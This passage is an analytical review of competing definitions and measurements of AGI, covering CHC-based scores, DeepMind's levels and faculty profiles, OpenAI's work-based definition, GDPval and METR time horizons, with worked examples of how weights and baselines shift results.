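Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested groupings of this kind more directly. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) and sorted the tasks into five groups, including working memory and social reasoning. If such groups reflect real abilities in models, a model's scores on two working-memory tasks should help predict its score on a third, beyond what its overall level predicts. When the researchers made predictions for model families they had held back from the analysis, their groups gave no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes.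 This result does not prove that models lack distinct abilities, and it is not a direct test of CHC theory, because the five groups are not the theory's domains.

One possible reason is that a model's overall level of ability affects its scores much more than its particular strengths do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns that the "abilities" researchers extract from such data are often just proxies for model size. Krakauer adds that models, unlike people, are not a natural population. Developers design each one to improve on the last, train them on overlapping data, and aim for high scores on known benchmarks.

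The same test may measure something different in a machine than in a person. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that psychological tests are calibrated on humans and may not be valid outside that population. In the n-back task, for example, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether the current letter matches the one two steps earlier, which requires remembering the recent letters. In Hou and colleagues' version, the earlier letters stayed in the model's context window, so it had nothing to memorise. Models still wrongly reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people, but these errors are poor evidence about memory capacity. The same doubt applies when Hendrycks and colleagues ask a model to repeat a short list that is still in its context window.

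A defender of the definition can reply that it needs CHC theory only as a checklist, because a machine that can do everything on a good list of human mental tasks as well as a person has a person's breadth, however its abilities are organised. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its domains in advance by taking them from an established theory, so nobody can drop the ones on which a favoured system does badly. It distinguishes this from the later choices of how to adapt and weight the tests, where the theory's independent origin offers no such protection.

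This reply is not enough, because graders can't test everything on the list and have to judge a whole ability from a few examples. Someone who can recite a limerick two days after hearing it can probably also recall a phone number, because these skills tend to go together in people. Without evidence that they also go together in machines, a grader has to test both. The theory is therefore more useful for choosing which areas to cover than for deciding how few tests each area needs.

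Readers may also mistake the total score for progress along a single path. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the idea that AI progresses in a straight line from narrow systems to human level and beyond. The paper builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. Such a system might have enormous effects while scoring well below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this possibility and list other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can do all of AI research without human help.

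### How much do the weights matter?

Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally, although CHC theory does not imply that hearing, for example, matters exactly as much as reasoning. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and because they do not know which abilities matter most in AI systems, and they concede that other weights would be reasonable.

The choice of weights has a large effect on the total, so a figure of "57% of the way to AGI" means little without them. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared 40%, it would score 74%.

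GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights also don't affect which systems count as AGI, as long as every domain has a positive weight, because a system then scores 100% exactly when it has full marks in every domain.

The weights within domains are less even. Transcribing speech is worth 4%, deduction 2% and planning only 1%. Because the threshold is strict, a system that had mastered everything except keeping a musical beat would score 99% and would not count as an AGI.

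A sum can also hide a serious weakness, so the authors recommend publishing the full profile alongside it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average.

### Who is the well-educated adult?

The phrase "well-educated adult" suggests someone with a degree, but full marks require more than that. Full marks for induction need a result at the 90th percentile. The science points depend on top grades in American Advanced Placement exams, and a top grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. The mathematics domain includes competition problems and multivariate calculus. The speed tests are easier, since the system only has to match the average well-educated adult. Few graduates would score 100%, and a lawyer who had forgotten calculus would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents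 a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the battery, rather than a typical graduate.

The standard also excludes people for reasons unrelated to their general intelligence. A deaf engineer would lose most of the points for auditory processing. The authors concede that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and some of the culture questions are about the United States. A scholar who has worked all her life in Mandarin could therefore score badly in several domains.

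One answer is that the definition is meant for judging machines, not people. A strict standard also makes a pass more convincing, since a system that scores 100% would have at least the breadth of nearly any individual. But the definition requires a score of 100% for a system to count as an AGI, rather than just treating that score as strong evidence, so a machine with exactly the deaf engineer's abilities would not qualify. As with the Marcus–Brundage tasks, failing the test does not show that a system is less general than an ordinary person.

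A human baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. *A Definition of AGI* gives human reference levels for many individual tests but no total human score for the whole battery. GPT-5's 57% would be 38 percentage points below the typical graduate's score if that score were 95%, but only 18 points below if it were 75%. Under Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal, which has its own list of ten faculties, people and machines would do the same tasks.

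## Google DeepMind's levels and cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal grew out of a framework its researchers published in 2023. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and six colleagues divided the path to AGI into levels, most of which correspond to a percentile of human performance. They described what a test for these levels should measure but did not propose one, because they thought the choice of tasks needed input from other organisations and disciplines.

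### Six principles for a definition

The authors examined nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, including Turing's game, OpenAI's Charter and the five tasks that Marcus had offered as a bet in 2022. They concluded that any definition should follow six principles:

1. Capabilities, not processes: what matters is what a system can do, not whether it thinks like a person or is conscious.
2. Generality and performance: an AGI must be able to do many kinds of task and do them well.
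3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones: robotic skills make a system more general, but an AGI does not need them. It does need metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), which here includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Potential, not deployment: a system that could do a job counts even if laws or social resistance prevent anyone from using it.
5. Ecological validity: test tasks should resemble real tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically.
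6. The path, not a single endpoint: a definition should have several levels, like the standard levels of automation for cars.

*Levels of AGI* focuses on capabilities, which rules out Gubrud's comparison with the brain's complexity and would also rule out Šprogar's demand that a system start without knowledge. It also requires performance, in response to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs because they could handle many topics, tasks and languages. The paper replies that breadth alone is not enough if a model can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong.

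Judging a system by its potential can conflict with ecological validity. "Levels of AGI" rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but acknowledged that it might be only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. A tester who measured potential by having a specialist write the prompts could rate the same system a whole level higher than one who measured everyday use by recruiting ordinary users.

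### The grid of performance and generality

The grid rates a system's performance separately for narrow and general systems. Its examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
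| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. "Levels of AGI" judged the language models of 2023 to be Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and anything that depended on factual accuracy. It therefore rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. These ratings were approximate because nobody had tested the models and a sample of people on the same tasks.

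The levels help explain some disagreements about AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used the term for the grid's Emerging AGI level. The DeepMind paper matches Legg's definition to Competent AGI and OpenAI's to Exceptional AGI, so two people could agree on a system's level and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI.

From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults with the relevant skill. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids crediting a system for beating people who have never tried the task, but someone has to decide who counts as skilled. A chess program that beats 80% of people who know the rules but only 30% of tournament players would be Competent by the first comparison and Emerging by the second.

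Competent AGI is also more demanding than its name suggests, because the comparison is only with skilled adults. If the tasks include accountancy, contract law and translation from Finnish, a Competent system has to match the median practitioner in most of them, a range of skills that no person has.

### A separate scale for autonomy

*Levels of AGI* distinguishes a system's ability from how much people let it do on its own. At autonomy level 0, people work without AI. At the next four levels, AI acts as a tool (checking grammar), a consultant (summarising documents on request), a collaborator (training a chess player) and an expert, which leads the work while people guide it. At level 5, it is a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes higher levels possible, but people may choose a lower one. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, might turn off self-driving to teach a teenager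 to drive.

The Google DeepMind researchers expected full autonomy to require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. That now looks too cautious for at least some kinds of work, because a system can evidently work alone in one field without matching people in most others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI run that autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. The paper nevertheless describes current models as "not yet general enough" to be AGI.

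### A system with seven strengths and three weaknesses

Suppose a test covers ten kinds of cognitive task. A system scores above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on seven of them and below the median on the other three, though never worse than an unskilled person. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system has reached the 99th percentile on most tasks and is an Exceptional AGI, one level below superintelligence. If "most" means at least 80%, it is an Emerging AGI, the rating ChatGPT received in 2023. It can't be rated Competent or Expert under any reading of "most", because none of its scores fall between the median and the 99th percentile.

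*Levels of AGI* (2023) has passages that support each verdict. It accepts that a system has a given level of generality for practical purposes if the system passes most of a suitable benchmark, including tasks that testers add later. A few sentences on, it predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably not 100%. It also says that testers can show a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. It leaves open for research what the exact share should be and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

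Even if testers agreed on a percentage, the result would still depend on how many tasks they counted in each area. If each of the seven strong areas contains ten tasks and each of the three weak ones contains forty, the system excels at 70 of 190 tasks, or 37%. It then fails even the majority rule, although its abilities have not changed.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, adopt a stricter reading, in which a system's AGI level is the floor of its general capability and its stronger abilities are spikes above that floor. By this rule, the system in the example is an Emerging AGI with seven spikes. They think a system with an Emerging floor is less likely to have large effects on society or jobs, even if it is very strong in some areas, because such effects probably also require a minimum level of skills such as memory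 or planning. With a higher floor, perhaps at the Competent level, the right spikes might let a system replace workers in some sectors before it became an Expert AGI.

They also show how to put different tasks on one scale. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 points on the AIME mathematics competition, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so it was 1.99 standard deviations above average. On the original ARC puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, which put it 1.02 standard deviations below average. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 standard deviations above average on AIME and 0.47 above on ARC.

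Two tasks are far too few for a rating, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. They also use two different baselines, describing the AIME sample as expert and the ARC sample simply as human. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been compared with ordinary adults in mathematics too, its mathematics score would have been higher and its profile more jagged. The AIME also has a low ceiling. A perfect score of 15 is only 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the 99th percentile is at about 2.3, so the exam could barely distinguish an Exceptional system from a Superhuman one.

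### Ten faculties in place of "most tasks"

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, published a framework that attempts to supply the measurements the levels lacked. It replaces the open-ended set of cognitive tasks with ten faculties drawn from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, whereas the ten-domain AGI Score adapts a single theory of how people differ.

| Faculty | What it covers | An ability within it |
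|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Recognising who is speaking |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching someone else |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
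| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the best explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | Directing thought and action towards goals | Holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | Designing a scientific experiment |
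| Social cognition | Understanding and responding to others | Negotiating with someone whose goals conflict |

The first eight are basic faculties. Problem solving and social cognition are composite because they require several basic faculties together. A system might remember instructions, reason correctly and plan well in separate tests but fail when a task needs all three at once.

The list covers what a system achieves, whatever mechanism it uses. Most current models, for example, receive text directly as data instead of seeing it on a page. Burnell and colleagues accept this, but require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. They also include deception and persuasion among the social skills, while noting that these can be harmful. A high score for social cognition therefore doesn't indicate that a system will behave well. Burnell and colleagues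 would study what a system tends to do separately from what it can do.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't count creativity as a faculty because the researchers doubt that anyone can measure it objectively, but it includes some of the abilities behind creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. The framework also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections. The researchers still recommend measuring speed alongside every faculty, because a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

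### From tasks to a profile

The evaluation has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. Some tasks should isolate a single ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answers. Testers should ideally keep the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. A third party should audit the tasks and the results, because outsiders cannot otherwise check a private test.

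In the second stage, a large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions, a comparison the 2023 ratings lacked.

In the third stage, testers build a profile of the system. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, and they report the ten percentages side by side. They also estimate the uncertainty in each percentage, which can come from poor tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended faculty, and random variation in the model's answers. High percentiles need especially large samples because among 100 people, for instance, the estimate of the 99th percentile depends on the scores of one or two individuals.

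Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

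If the ten kinds of task are the ten faculties, the system with seven strengths and three weaknesses clearly fits the first profile, because a single faculty below the median is enough. But testers still have to decide how to weigh strengths against weaknesses within each faculty, because they combine many tasks into one score. Memory, for example, has five main parts in the framework. Suppose a system is three standard deviations above the human average at remembering facts, two below at remembering events it has experienced, and average at the other three. Its mean is 0.2 standard deviations above the human average, so it would probably count as above the median in memory despite its very poor recall of events. The framework suggests more sophisticated statistical methods than a simple mean, but does not specify how much weight a severe weakness should have.

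The middle profile is also more demanding than it sounds. Half of the people in the sample are below the median in any one faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People's scores tend to rise and fall together, but even if they followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. Most educated adults would therefore have the profile that indicates "significant cognitive weaknesses". That profile can still be a reasonable diagnosis for machines, whose weaknesses may be much deeper than a person's, but it would be wrong to describe a system that passes in all ten faculties as average.

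### What testers have measured so far

Burnell and colleagues found that existing tests had their largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Alongside the framework, they announced a competition to fill those gaps. It ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes.

*Turn Bench*, which won the prize for executive functions, consists of simple turn-based games. One of its designers describes them in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes midway. In one game, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building. In the battle games,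 the player must discover which creatures are strong against which others and respond when the pattern changes.

All five human testers found the games trivial, while some leading models struggled. This is useful evidence of a weakness, but five people are too few for a representative baseline or a meaningful percentile. The designer also acknowledges that nothing yet links success in the games to success at practical work. He adds that, across the whole framework, a model's score may change with the wording of the prompt, so a low score may not show the best it can do.

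Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, went further and profiled six AI systems on their own list of 18 capabilities. They first had a language model grade questions from existing benchmarks on how much of each capability they required, from 0 to 5. They then inferred each system's level of a capability from the grade at which it began to fail. They compare this with knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts her future jumps better than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts at unspecified heights.

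The systems were strongest in language, social cognition and memory for facts. They were weakest in planning actions, working out what means would achieve a goal, and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, so the six systems had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. Object permanence is one of the universal human abilities that factor analysis cannot detect.

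However, Prunty and colleagues had no human sample. They wrote the grading scale guided by intuition about how many people could meet each demand, with level 1 for what most adults can do and level 5 for what only a small minority can. The profiles therefore show where the systems are relatively strong or weak, but not what percentage of people they outperform. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving selected questions to people, which would begin to provide that comparison.

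These projects carry out parts of the first stage and almost none of the second. In September 2026, Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis introduced the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI, with the words "As we near AGI". The heads of Google DeepMind evidently thought AGI was close but not yet here. Without measured human profiles, outsiders cannot use the company's framework to check how close AGI is or which faculties still fall short.

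### Which humans should a machine match?

Three Google DeepMind documents, all co-authored by Legg, each compare AI with a different group of people. The 2023 levels use skilled adults, the 2026 framework uses adults with a secondary education, and Genewein and colleagues use the median human. Genewein and colleagues equate their standard with Competent AGI, but the two can differ widely. Most people cannot read Finnish, so a system that understood a few sentences of a Finnish contract would outperform the median human at translating it. To be Competent at that task, the system would have to match the median person who can translate Finnish.

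The argument for using ordinary people as the baseline is that people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a definition that most people fail must be measuring something else. Definitions that require a machine to do whatever *any* human can do have this problem, because they combine the best physicist, the best novelist and the best negotiator into one imaginary person. Such a standard can also make progress look slower than it is, because a system might outperform most people at most tasks and still be far from AGI by that definition.

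Those who prefer a higher standard can reply that much of the interest in AGI, and much of the fear, concerns things few people can do. A typical adult cannot make a major scientific discovery, design a dangerous pathogen or improve an AI system. A machine that only matched that adult might change many jobs, but it would not by itself create the most extreme risks. On this view, calling it an AGI would wrongly suggest that the long-standing warnings about AGI apply to it.

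The first argument better explains what "general" means, since a person who cannot do physics is still generally intelligent. The second shows that comparing a system with ordinary adults is a poor way to judge how dangerous it is. Testers can use different comparison groups for these two purposes. Morris and colleagues recommend considering expert baselines for skills that affect safety or the economy, such as the coding ability needed for a cyberattack. A profile could show a system's percentile among experts next to its percentile among adults in general.

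Experts are expensive to recruit, and small samples make expert baselines noisy. The baseline also depends on which experts take part. A virologist and an organic chemist would set very different standards on a question about viruses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, treats expert performance as often the most informative comparison in those fields. It asks developers to report the number of participants, how they were recruited, and each expert's field and qualifications.

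*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, offers an example of a careful expert baseline. Its designers recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to the tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The researchers had the same time limit, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

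Using the best attempt as the baseline makes the standard depend on how many experts are tested. If testers pick experts at random, the better of two will on average be at the 67th percentile of experts, and the best of ten at the 91st. A system could therefore score above the baseline with two experts but below it with ten. Reporting each expert's score, or at least the median as well as the best, would make the comparison easier to interpret.

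Level 5 in the 2023 grid requires a system to outperform every individual, but people can achieve more by working together. Genewein and colleagues therefore use the most demanding baseline, which is a large, well-coordinated group of experts. They reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms such groups at virtually everything people do, and they have in mind tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

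They also limit these imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. Better tools and education make people more capable, so a human baseline rises over time. Without this limit, a group of people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. Lower baselines have a milder version of the same problem. If the people in a test may use the latest AI models, each new model raises the standard for the next. Banning such tools means comparing the machine with a way of working that many people have already given up.

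## Tests based on paid work

Some definitions count a system as an AGI if it can do enough of the work that employers now pay people to do. Most jobs draw on several mental faculties at once. Like an employer, a tester using one of these definitions judges the results without measuring any faculty separately.

### The three parts of OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition of this kind is the one in OpenAI's Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

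OpenAI has not used this wording consistently. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of OpenAI's co-founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead of "highly autonomous systems". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) counts 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter but two in the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026.

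"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes a system that needs a person at every step, but OpenAI sets no limit on how much help a system may have. Suppose a system can draft contracts alone, and better than most lawyers, but a lawyer must first find out and tell it what the client wants and what the other side will accept. A tester would have to decide whether that system counts as highly autonomous.

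"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker in a job or the best one, and it could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. A translation program might be slightly less accurate than a professional but finish in a minute for a few cents. Many customers would choose the program, though the professional still outperforms it on quality.

Measuring "most economically valuable work" requires a unit for counting work. For example, in an economy of 100 workers who all work the same hours, a machine might outperform people in three occupations.

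| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Distinct tasks | Does the machine outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10 | $60 | 10 | Yes |
| Accountant | 10 | $50 | 10 | Yes |
| Lawyer | 5 | $100 | 10 | Yes |
| Carer | 40 | $15 | 20 | No |
| Builder | 35 | $20 | 20 | No |

The machine outperforms people in 60% of the occupations, and those occupations earn 55% of all wages but contain only 43% of the tasks and 25% of the hours worked. It is therefore an AGI if the test counts occupations or wages, but not if it counts tasks or hours. If the test excludes physical work, carers and builders mostly drop out of the calculation, and the machine outperforms people at nearly everything that remains.

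Counting by occupation also gives no credit for partial success. A machine that could do only 90% of the tasks in every job would score 90% when counted by task and zero when counted by occupation.

Another problem with using wages is that the machine itself can change them. If cheap automated programming pushed programmers' pay down to $10 an hour, the machine's share of all wages would fall from 55% to 46%. It would no longer qualify as an AGI, even though its abilities had not declined. A tester can avoid this by using wages from a fixed date, before the machine affected them. Even then, the test would leave out unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children.

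### Nilsson's employment test and Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Stanford AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, in which AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Acceptable work is a lower standard than OpenAI's, since many employees do acceptable work without outperforming their colleagues.

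A thousand specialised machines could together do a high fraction of the jobs without any of them being general. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, but the fraction doesn't show whether they have done so. A tester would have to require a single system to do all the jobs counted.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, includes learning the job in his test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, he gives the test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call centre operator and then have it take calls, giving feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

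Keeping the job secret stops developers from tuning a system to it. Ng thinks this tuning happens, at least indirectly, with every published benchmark. As in Turing's imitation game, the judge can test anything, but the machine doesn't have to pretend to be human. Ng complains that contestants in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's game, did well by simulating typing errors.

Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must do, or how often it must succeed. A system that can match a skilled human in 60% of the jobs a judge might choose has a 60% chance of passing one job chosen at random, but only a 0.6% chance of passing ten. A system that can manage 95% of such jobs would pass all ten about 60% of the time. One trial would therefore be weak evidence of generality, but ten would take weeks and require ten groups of professionals for comparison.

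The result also depends on which professional the system is compared with. Somebody who has just had the same two days of call centre training as the system is much easier to match than an operator with ten years' experience. Comparison with the trainee is better for measuring how well the system learns, while comparison with the experienced operator is closer to what an employer wants to know before replacing experienced staff.

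### How GDPval compares models with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers many more occupations but uses much shorter assignments. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. They had the language model GPT-4o classify each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include compliance officers, film editors and concierges, together earn $3 trillion a year.

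Wages determine which occupations are in the benchmark, but each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public set of 220. A concierge's tasks therefore count as much towards the overall score as a compliance officer's, regardless of how much each occupation earns.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a task takes an expert seven hours on average. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, reports a shorter median of 2.34 hours for the public tasks.

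Other professionals from the same occupation grade the public tasks. They read the request and rank two or more unlabelled products, at least one of them by a human expert. A comparison takes over an hour. Each model attempts each task three times, and three people grade each attempt. The comparison is not perfectly blind because, for example, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders also agreed only 71% of the time, partly because they judge style and layout as well as accuracy.

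Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, with 47.6% of its products at least as good as the human expert's. In later results from the same project, the top model scored about 74%. These figures combine wins and ties, so a system that tied on every task would score 100% without outperforming anyone. The share of outright wins would be a better measure of AGI as OpenAI defines it.

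GDPval is less useful for measuring autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues put the necessary context into each request, whereas a real employee often has to work out what the task is. When they gave a model less context, its performance fell. They also left out physical work, tasks that need confidential data or a company's own software, and tasks that involve talking to other people. The contract-drafting system described earlier could do very well on GDPval because it would not have to speak to the client itself.

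GPT-6 Astra has no published comparison with humans on GDPval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but none on GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Astra on its own adaptation of GDPval. This version uses Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results against each other. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol.

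Astra took 24 steps per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done worse because it stopped too early. An Elo gap between two models does not show whether either is better than a professional. Patwardhan and colleagues see an advantage in being able to replace the human baseline with ever stronger models, which would keep the benchmark from saturating. GDPval could then still rank models, but it would no longer measure whether they outperform people.

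The sample of work is also still small. *Joules-to-GDP* adds 83 tasks, with a median length of four hours, from 36 more occupations, such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. This brings the total to 80 of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues calculated wages.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete rather than the number of occupations they cover. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. The human time indicates the task's difficulty, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

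METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the estimate is two hours. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates.

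The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and its formula can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The symbols mean the following:

- t is the time that the task takes a person.
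- h is the system's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.
- β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.56, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. At 99% reliability, the curve implies a horizon of only about half a minute. METR does not report that figure because measuring it properly would require many more very short tasks.

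A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those safely, even though its average success rate is poor.

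The curve also assumes that difficulty rises steadily each time the time a human needs doubles. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

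The human times are another weak point. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The measure is therefore more reliable for the speed of progress than for the length of task that a given model can handle.

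### Current horizons at 50% and 80% reliability

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure leading models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update and includes new, longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, which is presumably METR's usual 50%. Most of the human times used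 to calculate the new figure are estimates.

No one has published a comparable figure for Astra at 80%. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. The ratio was 4.6 for OpenAI's older o3, which had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes. METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends. If similar ratios still hold, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to roughly seven to nine hours at 80%.

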